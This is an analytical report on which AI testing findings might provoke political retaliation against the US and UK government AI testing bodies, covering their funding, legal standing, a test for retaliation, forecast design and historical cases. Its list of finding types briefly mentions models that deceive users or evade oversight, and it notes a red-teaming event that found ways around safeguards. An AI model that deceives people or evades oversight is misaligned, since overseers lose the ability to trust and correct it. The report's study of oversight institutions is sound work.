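# Which AI testing findings would most likely provoke political retaliation against government safety institutes

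## Government AI testing bodies and who controls them

Government AI testing bodies are public organisations that evaluate advanced AI models, mainly for risks to national security and public safety. The two best known, both created in 2023, are a small office in the US Commerce Department and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute. They produce findings, which are specific results or conclusions from tests, but neither can order a company to change a model or keep it off the market.

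Government AI tests can produce findings that the governments paying for them do not want, such as that a well-connected company's model is dangerous, that a foreign rival has caught up, or that the industry's voluntary promises are not working. The politicians who receive these findings also control the testing body's money, leaders, remit and permission to publish. They could retaliate by using any of these to hurt the body because of what it found. A forecast of retaliation therefore has to start from what the tests produce and who controls each of these things.

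### What the tests produce

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models in existence. That threshold moves every few months, so it is awkward to write into law. The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill to give the US centre a statutory basis, left the definition to the centre's director, who would have 180 days to publish one and could revise it later.

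In a pre-release test, a company gives government testers access to its model, usually over a remote connection. It sometimes supplies a version without the normal refusals so that testers can measure what the model could do if someone bypassed those refusals. The testers set tasks with a checkable outcome, such as breaking into a mock computer network. They run each task many times, because a model's output varies between attempts, and score the results. Specialists also search by hand for wording that gets the model to help with something it should refuse. The results go to officials and to the company, which can fix faults before launch.

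These methods yield roughly four kinds of finding. The most familiar is that a model has a dangerous capability, such as carrying out a cyberattack or giving real help towards a biological weapon. The second kind concerns safeguards, the barriers between that capability and a malicious user. A very capable model with strong safeguards may be safer to release than a weaker one with none. The third is unwanted behaviour, where the model itself deceives its users, evades oversight or acts outside its instructions. The fourth is a comparison that ranks models by company or country. The AI Security Institute lists research on cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment (whether systems reliably behave as intended), human control of misbehaving systems, autonomy and influence on people's views. The House bill would add a standing duty to compare American systems with those of foreign adversaries.

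A testing body's findings can reach the public through the company whose model it tested. AI companies publish a "system card" or "model card" with each major model, describing its tests and known weaknesses. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy outlet Transformer, points out that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute but none found by the US centre. A government that stops its testing body from publishing a finding may therefore still see the company publish it.

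### The US centre

The centre began in 2023, under President Biden, as the US AI Safety Institute. According to MeriTalk, it was from the start part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement science. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

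The US centre for AI safety is a unit of NIST, which is an agency of the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November 2026, calls the centre "an independent division of the Commerce Department", but it is not independent in law. An independent agency in the American sense stands outside the departments, and traditionally the president may dismiss its leaders only for cause. The House bill would invite the commerce secretary to study whether to make the centre an agency of the department, which would be pointless if it already were one. The same story reports that NIST's head is also the centre's acting director, and that a White House office recently asked centre officials to report to it informally.

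The centre has less than a third of the UK institute's headcount, according to Transformer, which describes the centre's technical talent as some of the strongest in Washington. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. The centre gets access to models through voluntary agreements with companies including Google, Microsoft and xAI. Neither companies nor other parts of the federal government have a legal duty to act on what the centre tells them.

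### The UK institute

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Thian, in *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*, calls it the world's first publicly backed body of its kind. It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and has more than 100 technical staff. The institute reports annual funding of £66 million, and it has priority access to publicly funded computing worth over £1.5 billion.

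The AI Security Institute has closer ties to the centre of government than its American counterpart. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The institute wrote directly to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026, and Downing Street published the letter the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026).

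None of this gives the institute legal power. When a member of Parliament asked in July 2025 whether it would get statutory powers, the minister Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied that the government thought existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. Asked in October about binding regulatory functions, Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, described the institute's commitment to research. In March 2026 the ministerial account, given by Narayan (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence*, was still that the institute "collaborates with leading AI developers". Companies give it models before release voluntarily and could stop.

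### Reconciling the budget figures

Published figures for the US centre range from $10 million to about $15 million a year, and estimates of the gap with Britain range from six-fold to eight-fold. The figures differ mostly because each source includes different things.

The $10 million comes from Congress. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the centre received that sum in fiscal year 2026 and in each of the two years before. Transformer also counts a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for updating government computer systems. The centre is spreading the loan over two years, which adds $5 million a year and brings the annual total to $15 million.

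The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing, implies a third figure of about $11 million. According to the briefing, the administration's request for fiscal year 2027 includes an extra $16.053 million for the centre, which would bring it to $27 million from $10.947 million. The $0.947 million exactly matches a routine adjustment that the briefing lists separately under NIST's AI work, so the underlying base is very probably the same $10 million.

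The British institute's £66 million is worth about $89 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (£120 million to $161 million). That is 5.9 times $15 million, which agrees with Transformer's "almost six times". It is 8.9 times $10 million, so the Associated Press's "about one-eighth" slightly overstates the American centre's relative funding. Neither ratio seems to include the additional £120 million that the British government promised the institute in October 2026. By any of these measures the US centre is poorly funded, and losing a few million dollars would seriously damage it.

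### Who can punish each body

Four groups hold power over each body. How they exercise it differs between the two countries, mainly because the US Congress must approve funding and often disagrees with the president, while a British government normally has a majority in the House of Commons.

| Who | US centre | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Head of government | The president can have the director removed, hand the centre's work to other offices, or request less money for it | The prime minister can replace the responsible minister, move the institute to another department, or stop consulting it |
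| Minister | The commerce secretary can replace the director, change the centre's name and tasks, and hold back its reports | The technology secretary can rename the institute, redefine its subjects, and influence its leadership and publications |
| Finance ministry | The White House budget office drafts the yearly request and controls the release of funds | The Treasury sets the department's multi-year settlement and grants or refuses additions |
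| Legislature | Congress votes the money each year, can attach conditions, and can summon officials | Parliament votes the department's spending plan and can question ministers |

Some of these powers need only one person's decision. According to Transformer, the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, in April 2026, four days into the job, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. No vote preceded either step. In Britain, the technology secretary renamed the institute in 2025 by announcing it. "I am renaming our AI Safety Institute," the secretary said in a ministerial statement in UK Parliament's records, which also places freedom of speech and bias outside the institute's focus.

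Budget changes take longer and involve more people. The administration proposed cutting NIST's 2026 budget by 28%, but McKenzie (2026), in *Kratsios Calls on Congress to Back Federal AI Strategy*, found Congress on course to keep it roughly level. As of spring 2026, the White House's 2027 request would cut NIST's budget by more than half while nearly tripling the centre's own funds. Congress only partly protects the centre's funding, however. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes the 2026 appropriation as "up to $10 million", which sets a maximum but no minimum, so the department could apparently spend less on the centre without asking anyone.

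In Britain the Treasury matters most. Budget papers from UK Parliament show that the Treasury agrees a settlement with DSIT and adds to it for particular purposes, and the government then puts the total to Parliament as an Estimate, the formal request for spending. The institute is a small item in that total, so a minister could cut its budget without a separate vote. The October 2026 increase came through the same process, in a package that HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) set out.

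### What a founding statute would change

Neither body has a founding statute, a law that creates it and lists its duties. The executive set up each one by its own decision and can rename it, give it new tasks or close it in the same way. NIST has a statute, but it protects the agency and not any particular office inside it. When a body is established by statute, ministers must keep it running and ensure that it carries out its listed duties until the legislature changes the law. Any further protection depends on the statute's wording.

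The AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) is the nearest the US centre has come to being established by law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 18 June 2026 with four co-sponsors, and the House Science Committee approved it a week later by 29 votes to none. The text that went to the committee would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST to make voluntary testing agreements with companies and evaluate both American and foreign systems. The centre's director would have a seat in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments straight to the National Security Council, which would make it harder to bypass the centre quietly. The commerce secretary would have to report to Congress each year on the centre's budget and goals.

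The bill offers little protection against most forms of punishment. It does not limit the director's removal, so the commerce secretary, who appoints the director, could also dismiss one. The director would decide whether to publish evaluations but, without job security, would be poorly placed to go against the secretary's wishes. Information from a company could become public only with that company's consent. The bill denies the centre any regulatory or enforcement authority, and the section would expire five years after enactment.

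The bill also does not guarantee money. It authorises $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, but Congress must still appropriate the funds each year. Obernolte called the sum insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the increase. Transformer attributes the lower figure to a House rule that caps what such bills may authorise. The unanimous vote and the support for more funding suggest that anyone who wanted Congress to cut the centre as a punishment would have found few allies on that committee in the summer of 2026.

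The draft Great American AI Act is far more ambitious. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page discussion draft on 4 June 2026 for public comment before formal introduction. It would write the centre into law and provide $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, FedScoop reported. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish assessments of their models' risks and hire outside auditors licensed by the centre, according to Cybersecurity Dive. One section would move the centre out of NIST but keep it within Commerce. Licensing auditors would give the centre a role close to a regulator's, and new ways to anger companies with allies in government.

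The draft would also let federal law override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Transformer judges that this provision was too broad for most Democrats and all but ended the draft's chances in the current Congress. Its sponsors have since tried to pass it in pieces. The largest is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Baeza Garcia traced to the earlier draft (2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Obernolte introduced it on 23 July with five co-sponsors. Its main requirements are audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*).

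Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Any bill that has not become law when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

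## Deciding what counts as retaliation for a finding

Retaliation is a harmful act that someone takes against a testing body or its staff because of a finding they knew about. Governments also dismiss directors, cut budgets and drop research subjects for reasons unrelated to any test result. Counting all of those acts would make findings look much riskier for testing bodies than they are. An act therefore counts as retaliation only if it passes a four-part test:

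1. There was an identifiable finding, meaning a particular result with a date.
2. The person who acted, or who prompted the act, knew of the finding.
3. The act harmed the testing body or its staff.
4. The act would probably not have happened without the finding.

American courts and tribunals often decide whether an employer punished someone for speaking up, and their rulings show how the evidence for each part can mislead. These cases involve individual employees rather than whole offices, so the legal rules need some adapting.

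### Evidence of a finding, knowledge and harm

A published report is the clearest evidence of a finding. If the finding is unpublished, a briefing note, sworn testimony or the company's own system card may be enough. The most common mistake is to treat a research topic as a finding. A minister who stops research on bias may never have seen the results of a bias test. Frequent publication also makes it harder to link a dismissal to a particular finding. If an institute releases a result every month, any dismissal will fall within weeks of one, and a critic can later pick whichever finding seems to explain it.

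Under US whistleblower law, employees whose main job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing must prove an actual retaliatory motive, while others can start by showing that the official knew of their disclosure and acted soon afterward. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal civil servants' appeals, explained this difference in *Salazar v. Department of Veterans Affairs* (2022). According to the Senate report behind the rule, employers ordinarily judge auditors by what they disclose, but the law should still protect an auditor whose employer retaliates over a refusal to water down a report. AI testers, like auditors, routinely produce unwelcome results, so an action that merely comes soon after one is weak evidence of retaliation.

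Distribution lists, meeting records and public remarks can show who knew of a finding. In the Salazar case, a vehicle supervisor had emailed his own manager about missing government cars and fuel cards, so nobody disputed that the manager knew. A minister's knowledge is harder to prove, because publication shows only that the minister could have read the report. Even if the person who signed the order knew nothing, others involved may have known. FEDmanager's *MSPB* describes a case in which the panels that scored job applicants had no actual knowledge of an employee's disclosures, but the board held that this did not end the employee's claim. PEER's *Whitmore Case Gives Clear and Convincing Evidence Burden Teeth*, a summary of a 2012 appeals court ruling, adds that an agency may choose remote officials to "build a more defensible case". The test therefore covers whoever prompted the act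 as well as whoever signed it.

Harm usually shows up in personnel orders and budget tables, and it can be less severe than a dismissal. The board counted a delayed training course and rewritten performance standards among the acts against Salazar. GANHRI's *NHRIs, human rights defenders at ongoing risk of reprisals*, a survey of national human rights institutions, lists smear campaigns and budget cuts alongside arrests of staff. Some acts both help and hurt, such as moving testers closer to the president, which could reduce their independence but bring prominence and perhaps money, as ABC News reported of the US centre. Under the test, neither criticism alone nor the refusal of a budget increase that nobody had promised counts as harm.

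### Evidence that the finding caused the act

Courts use different standards of causation. The D.C. Circuit (2021) explained that a federal whistleblower must first show that a disclosure was a "contributing factor" in the agency's action. The agency can still win by proving, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted anyway. The standard is harder to meet for employees who allege retaliation under the main US job discrimination law. *Timing Isn't Everything*, an article in the SMU Law Review, explains that they must prove "but-for" causation, meaning that the employer would not have acted without the complaint. The four-part test uses the but-for standard, with "probably" meaning a chance above 50%, because a forecast is about the difference a finding makes, and a contributing factor may make no difference.

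Timing is the easiest kind of evidence to collect and to overrate. The whistleblower tribunal accepts a gap of one to two years, but only as initial evidence, and the agency may then give its own explanation. Courts require much shorter gaps when they rely on timing alone. Proskauer's *Kama v. Mayorkas, 107 F.4th 1054 (9th Cir. 2024)* (2024) describes a dismissal 56 days after a complaint. The appeals court called that interval relatively long and did not accept it as sufficient proof. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), a gap of 20 months by itself suggested no causal link. The court also held, in a passage that the legal newsletter *Employment Discrimination* (2001) quotes, that going ahead with a plan made before the complaint is "no evidence whatsoever of causality".

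Stated reasons can hide retaliation or falsely suggest it. Officials rarely cite an embarrassing test result in a dismissal letter, and a politician may boast of punishing an institute for a finding when the decision was made months earlier. Internal documents are better evidence, especially drafts that show whether the decision came before the finding, but governments seldom release them. Motive alone is weak evidence. The whistleblower tribunal accepts that officials can have a motive to retaliate when a disclosure merely reflects badly on their agency, and by that standard they would have a motive after almost any unwelcome finding.

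Outsiders often get their best evidence on whether an act was retaliation by comparing the institute with similar bodies. If a minister removes the heads of five research offices and only one office had produced an unwelcome finding, the finding probably had little to do with that head's removal. The comparison fails when the other offices differ in a relevant way, such as having a director who is legally protected from dismissal.

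### Acts that look like retaliation

A new government's change of priorities is the hardest to tell apart from retaliation, because it can suddenly make old work unwelcome. In 1979 the US Senate held hostile hearings on the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency, and Congress then halted its most controversial investigations. *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, a 1982 article by Weingast and Moran, traced the clash to new members of the Senate subcommittee that oversaw the agency, though many observers thought the agency had overreached. Only two of the subcommittee's six members in 1977 had served on it a year earlier. Between 1977 and 1979 its average score on a liberal voting index fell from 57 to 26, while the full Senate's fell only from 46 to 38. The commission was still pursuing cases that the earlier members had encouraged. This was one agency, and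 its cases did give the new members something to object to. Even so, it is a reason to check whether a politician opposed a body's whole line of work before a particular finding appeared.

General spending cuts are easier to distinguish from retaliation. If a department and its testing body both lose 20% of their budgets, the general cut explains the body's loss, but if the body loses 60%, the other 40 points need another explanation. Rivalry between agencies can also lead to leadership changes that look like retaliation. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports, citing The Information, that the administration planned to transfer three senior officials from the US centre. A White House official cited coordination problems. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre. A dispute over who runs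 the centre could explain the planned transfer even if no finding provoked it.

Classifying a report on security grounds keeps it from the public, but it may be the right response to a test that shows how to make a weapon. It becomes suspicious if officials classify embarrassing results and release flattering ones with the same technical detail. When officials dismiss someone for past employment or party loyalty, the cause existed before the finding, such as a job at a disfavoured firm or a donation to the other party. If the government had known about that background for a year and acted only after a report, the background may be a pretext. The same checks apply to real dismissals in other agencies.

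### Prevention

Prevention means stopping a finding before anyone outside sees it. An official can hold back a finished report, managers can decline to run a test, and staff can soften a conclusion because they expect trouble. Blocking one report is prevention, not retaliation, unless whoever blocks it also harms the body or its staff. A general ban on publishing harms the body, so a publication stop like the one at the US centre in June 2026 would be retaliation if an earlier finding caused it.

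An earlier example, from before the US centre's recent troubles, involves its parent agency, NIST. In October 2024 NIST and the company Humane Intelligence ran a two-day event where about 40 researchers attacked AI systems, including Meta's Llama model, and found 139 new ways around their safeguards. NIST never published the report on the event. Several people told WIRED that officials withheld it to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. *unofficial publication* (2025), a participant's blog post, confirms that the report never came out and hints at the same motive by pointing to the date, January 2025. The motive remains uncertain, because a former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden, and another theory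 was that the government had turned its attention to weapons of mass destruction.

Nobody had to punish NIST for that report, because it never embarrassed anyone. Weingast and Moran describe the same effect in Congress, where the more effective the threat of punishment (the "club behind the door") is, the less often legislators need to carry it out. Few reprisals may therefore mean either that politicians tolerate bad news or that little of it gets out.

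Prevention also distorts the base rate, the share of past findings that led to a reprisal. Suppose a body produces 20 unwelcome findings, of which five would provoke a reprisal if published and 15 would not. The true rate is 25%. If cautious managers hold back four of the five dangerous findings, outsiders see 16 findings and one reprisal, or about 6%. The published findings that brought no reprisal are mostly ones that someone had already judged safe to release. A forecaster who applied the 6% rate to a dangerous finding that leaked would greatly underestimate the risk of reprisal.

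Nobody can simply add the missing cases back. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Silencing Science Tracker Revamped Amid Trump Administration's Attacks on Science* (2026) announced the relaunch of the Silencing Science Tracker, an American database that had by then recorded over 700 government attacks on science since November 2016. The database has a category for self-censorship, but according to its definitions, which The Living Library reproduces, it is often difficult to tell whether self-censorship is occurring or what caused it.

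### Four invented cases

*A minister dismisses a director the day after a critical report.* The finding, the harm and the close timing are all clear. This is probably retaliation if the minister had read the report and no earlier plan to dismiss the director comes to light. It probably isn't if the dismissal letter was drafted the week before, or if evidence shows that the director rushed the report out because they knew the dismissal was coming.

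If a finance ministry proposes cutting a safety institute's budget by 10% and an unwelcome report appears a month later, carrying out the cut is not retaliation, because the ministry had already planned it. The Supreme Court used this reasoning in 2001. The cut could be retaliation if the ministry had seen a draft of the report before proposing it. If the ministry raises the cut to 40% after the report appears, the extra 30 points could be budget reprisal.

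*A new minister drops research on bias.* This is remit narrowing, and on these facts it doesn't count as retaliation for a finding because there is no identifiable finding. It would count if the minister had complained about a particular test of a favoured firm's chatbot and left the body's other social research alone.

*A government classifies a report and promotes its author.* The public can't see the finding, but neither the institute nor the author has obviously suffered, so this counts as a publication stop and possibly as prevention. The new job is worth checking, because a promotion to a post with no access to models could be a polite way of removing the author from testing.

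### A forecast question that can be scored

"Will politicians retaliate against a testing body?" is a poor forecast question because people might never agree on the answer. The forecasting platform Metaculus recommends the "clairvoyance test", which a question passes if someone who could see the future could say definitively whether the event happened. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* also call for defined terms, fixed dates and fall-back sources. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, the psychologist Tetlock (2015) said that questions this precise tend to be small, while policymakers care about large and vague ones. Tetlock suggested asking several precise questions that each help to answer the large one. Two such questions are enough to cover retaliation.

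Both start from a finding that the US centre or UK institute publishes or delivers to ministers during 2027. Both cover the same adverse acts by someone with authority over the body:

- removing, forcing out or bypassing its director;
- cutting or withholding at least 10% of its annual money, or formally proposing to;
- removing a subject from its remit;
- banning it from publishing results in general.

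| | Strict version | Loose version |
|---|---|---|
| What must happen | An adverse act within twelve months of the finding, and a document linking the two | An adverse act within twelve months of the finding |
| Last date for evidence | 31 December 2029 | 31 December 2028 |
| Sources that settle it | An order, email, sworn testimony, court ruling, official inquiry or on-record statement by someone involved in the decision | Government announcements and budget papers; failing those, reports by two independent news organisations |
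| Disputed motives | A panel chosen in advance decides whether the document shows that the finding probably caused the act | Motive does not matter |

The loose version needs exclusions. *Best practices for question writing* warns of "spurious resolutions", where an event fits the question's wording but not its intent. Its example is a question about deaths in the South China Sea, meant to capture conflict, that could be resolved by a warship accidentally running over a fishing boat. For the same reason, a director's illness or the planned end of a contract should not count. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* also asks whether the headline makes a stronger claim than the criteria, so the loose question should have "adverse act" in its title instead of "retaliation".

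The strict version's panel is based on an idea Tetlock credits to Drazen Prelec of MIT, which is to have forecasters predict an expert panel's verdict when no clear definition exists. Panel members should judge the evidence separately before they confer. Barbati-Dajches, Ellickson and colleagues (2026), in *Attacks on Science Tracker Methodology*, took a similar precaution and measured their coders' agreement with a statistic that corrects for chance. Officials' denials should not settle the matter, and anonymous press reports should not count as documents.

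The strict version can never be more probable than the loose one, because every event that satisfies the strict version also satisfies the loose one. The gap may be large. Suppose, for illustration, that an adverse act follows 40% of unwelcome findings within a year, but also occurs in 30% of comparable years without one. The finding then accounts for the ten-point difference, so the probability of retaliation in that period is 10%. If a document surfaces in half of the retaliation cases, the strict probability is 5%. Documents may well surface less often than that, given that the former officials who told the Associated Press about the US centre's new reporting arrangement insisted on anonymity to protect current staff.

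The 30% in this example is the figure most likely to mislead. It has to come from the same body that published the finding, because a body that changes directors every few months will satisfy the loose version after almost any finding, welcome or not. It also has to cover years with similar politics, because an election or a change of minister can raise the number of adverse acts regardless of test results.

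## Finding comparable cases in other government bodies

The US centre and the UK institute date only from 2023. Their histories are too short to give a reliable base rate, so a forecaster has to start from a reference class, a set of comparable past cases. The closest match is government expert bodies whose findings displeased people with power over them. Six of the seven best-known cases are American, so the set is a better guide to the US centre than to the UK institute.

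| Body and date of the act | Finding | Who it hurt | Act | Delay | Reason officials gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency for Health Care Policy and Research (AHCPR), 1995–96 | Surgery helps few patients with acute back pain | Back surgeons | Budget cut and end of guideline work | Up to 16 months | Smaller government |
| Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), 1995 | None that historians agree on | Disputed | Closure | Unclear | Saving money, duplicated work |
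| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), 1996 | A gun in the home goes with a higher risk of homicide there | Gun owners' groups | Ban on using injury research money to promote gun control | About three years | The agency was campaigning, not researching |
| UK drugs advisory council, 2009 | Alcohol does more harm than many illegal drugs | Home secretary | Dismissal of the chairman, David Nutt | Days after a paper, three months after the lecture behind it | The chairman had lobbied against policy |
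| US election security agency, 2020 | The presidential election was secure | President Trump | Dismissal of the director, Christopher Krebs | Five days | The statement was "highly inaccurate" |
| US National Intelligence Council, May 2025 | Venezuela's government was not working with a criminal gang | President Trump | Dismissal of the acting chair and deputy | A week after publication | Political bias |
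| US Bureau of Labor Statistics, August 2025 | Weak job growth in July, and 258,000 fewer jobs in May and June than first reported | President Trump | Dismissal of the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer | Same day | The figures were "rigged" |

### Injured interests and the fire alarm

Congress created the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research (AHCPR) in 1989 to study which medical treatments work. Its December 1994 guideline, *Acute Low Back Problems in Adults* (Bigos, Bowyer and Braen), reported that 80% of patients with sciatica eventually recover with or without surgery. It said surgery could be expected to help patients who had physical signs of a damaged nerve root, confirmed by scans. The *Los Angeles Times* article *Experts Push Low-Tech Care for Back Pain* called the advice a rebuff to surgeons and a validation of their competitors, chiropractors.

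The North American Spine Society, the main professional group for back surgeons, attacked the panel's methods and accused AHCPR of wasting public money, according to *Newtered*, an article on Congress under Speaker Newt Gingrich. Panel member Richard Deyo later said that the panel's doubts about spinal fusion had set off a "well-organized letter writing campaign to Congress" (Dynamic Chiropractic's *AHCPR Low Back Guideline Is Obsolete, Says Richard Deyo, MD*). The House Budget Committee put AHCPR on a list of 140 federal programmes to eliminate. The agency narrowly survived, and in 1999 Congress renewed it by a large margin under a new name and mandate (*AHCPR and the changing politics of health services research*, 2003).

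Accounts of the budget cut differ. The Incidental Economist's *The strange tale of back pain and AHCPR*, by a researcher whose fellowship the agency was funding, puts it at around 20%. Dynamic Chiropractic's *AHCPR Undergoes Reconstructive Surgery* says Congress halved the budget, but it also misdates the guideline by almost a year, so the smaller figure is more credible. In April 1996 the agency announced that it would stop developing guidelines.

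AHCPR would probably have lost some money even if it had not angered the surgeons. Republicans had won the House a month before the guideline appeared, on a promise to shrink government, and most programmes on the list had no conflict with surgeons. The end of AHCPR's guideline work is better evidence of retaliation, because the surgeons had complained about the guideline. The case is therefore a clearer example of retaliation through narrowing an agency's remit than through cutting its budget.

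Political scientists use the term "fire alarm" oversight for cases where legislators wait for complaints from people an agency has hurt and then look into them. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) contrasts this with "police patrols", in which legislators inspect samples of an agency's work on their own initiative. Responding to complaints takes less time than patrols, which mostly turn up nothing that voters care about, and legislators can take credit for helping the people who complained. As a result, an agency can be in more political danger from an accurate finding that hurts an organised group than from a mistaken one that may pass unnoticed because it hurts nobody in particular.

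Legislators do not always respond to an alarm. Hall and Miler (2008) observed that researchers knew much more about the procedures that let Congress control agencies than about when individual legislators choose to step in. The surgeons were lucky to complain when a new majority was already looking for programmes to cut.

After a 1993 study linked guns in the home to homicide, the National Rifle Association campaigned against the CDC centre that had funded it. Congress barred the centre from spending money to "advocate or promote gun control" and moved $2.6 million to other work, the amount the centre had spent on firearm research the year before. The restriction did not forbid research, but its wording was vague enough that the agency largely avoided the subject for more than two decades.

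### A closure with no agreed cause

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) advised Congress on science and technology. In early 1995, it had a budget of $21.97 million and 190 employees, and its oversight board had six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties (AIP's *On the Edge*, 1995). Congress closed OTA that September. *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* (Leary, 1995) described it as widely praised for impartial advice.

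The official reasons for closing the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) were cost and duplication. The Los Angeles Times article *Congress' Own 'Think Tank' Falls Victim to Cuts by GOP* (1995) presented the closure as a saving of $22 million a year and raised the question of whether the office had repeated studies available elsewhere. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, found that members of Congress had already worried about duplication when they first debated creating the office. Greenberg, in *Bring Back OTA*, blamed "political pique" as well as penny-pinching.

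People who suspect retaliation often point to a 1984 OTA paper that judged a near-perfect shield against nuclear missiles, a favourite project of President Reagan, too remote a prospect to guide policy. That is a weak explanation because OTA closed eleven years after the paper, and the new majority's promise to cut spending, including Congress's own, is enough to explain the closure. OTA therefore fails the first part of the test for retaliation, which requires a particular finding to explain what happened.

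The case still shows that establishing a body by law does not guarantee its survival. Graves and Schuman (2019) note in *Fact Sheet* that the law establishing OTA remains in force. Congress cut OTA's funding to zero, and it could do the same to a US centre established by statute.

### Leaders who dismiss the people who contradict them

Krebs ran the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American elections from hacking. On 12 November 2020 the agency joined other election officials in calling that month's vote "the most secure in American history". They added that there was no evidence that any voting system had changed or lost votes. Trump, who was claiming that fraud had cost him the election, dismissed Krebs by tweet on 17 November and cited the statement as the reason. Few officials put their reason for a reprisal in writing, so the case easily passes all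 four parts of the test. In April 2025, back in office, Trump revoked Krebs's security clearance and ordered an investigation of his time in government. A forecast covering only twelve months would have missed this second reprisal.

The National Intelligence Council case is less certain. The council combines the work of US intelligence agencies into assessments for senior officials. The administration had justified deporting Venezuelan immigrants under a 1798 law by saying that Venezuela's government directed the gang Tren de Aragua. A council memo found no coordination between the two, and the government released it in response to a public records request. A week later, according to the Associated Press article *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials*, the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, dismissed the council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof.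 Gabbard's office said that both opposed Trump but gave no examples. Russell's *Gabbard fires top intel officials after accusing them of politicizing work* adds that a spokeswoman called them Biden administration holdovers and seemed to treat the memo's release as an illegal leak.

Retaliation is the likelier explanation for the dismissals of Collins and Langan-Riekhof, who had stayed on under the new administration since January and lost their posts only after the memo became public. But new administrations often replace senior officials, and Gabbard was reorganising the council at the same time. Without a document linking the memo to the dismissals, the evidence for retaliation is much weaker than in the Krebs case.

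Nutt chaired the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, which gives the British government independent advice. In a July 2009 lecture, he returned to a ranking of drugs by harm that he and colleagues had published in The Lancet in 2007. The ranking rated alcohol worse than most of the illegal drugs in the lower two of Britain's three legal classes (Institute of Alcohol Studies' *Prof David Nutt sacked from Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs*). A paper based on the lecture came out in late October. The home secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed Nutt on 30 October, saying that there could not be "public confusion between scientific advice and policy" (Corbyn (2009), in *Nutt sacked by Home Secretary*). Johnson's letter, quoted in The Independent, accused Nutt of going beyond evidence into lobbying.

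The ranking had been public for two years when Nutt was dismissed, and the government had made him chairman after it appeared. A previous home secretary had also reprimanded him for his remarks. A quieter adviser with the same data would probably have kept the job, so the dismissal is better evidence of the risk in criticising policy than of the risk in a finding alone. It also caused problems for the government. Corbyn (2009), in *Outrage over drug adviser's dismissal*, reported two resignations from the council within a week and an official inquiry into the council's future. A House of Commons committee then asked Johnson to explain himself and published his reply (UK Parliament, *Home Secretary responds to MPs on sacking of Professor Nutt*, 2009).

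These dismissals didn't require an outside group to alert Congress, because each finding had embarrassed someone who could act on it. Leaders removed individuals within days. When an outside group had to persuade Congress first, the response took a year or more and targeted the institution's funding or remit.

### Why famous cases overstate the risk

Six of the seven famous cases include a harmful act that a finding may have caused, but 86% can't be taken as the reprisal rate because the reprisals made these cases famous. Suppose expert bodies produce 1,000 unwelcome findings, 20 of which lead to a reprisal, and newspapers cover every reprisal but only ten of the findings that politicians ignored. Someone working from newspapers would count 20 reprisals in 30 cases, or 67%, when the true rate is 2%.

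The same bias affects any list of warning signs. If most reprisals follow findings that contradict a leader, such findings look dangerous, but contradiction may be just as common among findings that brought no reprisal. A forecaster therefore also needs null cases, which are unwelcome findings that went unpunished. To find them, the forecaster can choose one body and a fixed period, list every unwelcome finding, and record what followed each one.

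### Counting what followed unwelcome audits

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, suits this method well. It publishes rulings on whether agencies have handled public money lawfully. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 restricts a president's power to withhold money Congress has approved, and it requires GAO to tell Congress about any withholding the president has not reported (GAO's *Impoundment Control Act*). GAO's managers therefore have less room to suppress an awkward finding than managers at an AI testing body.

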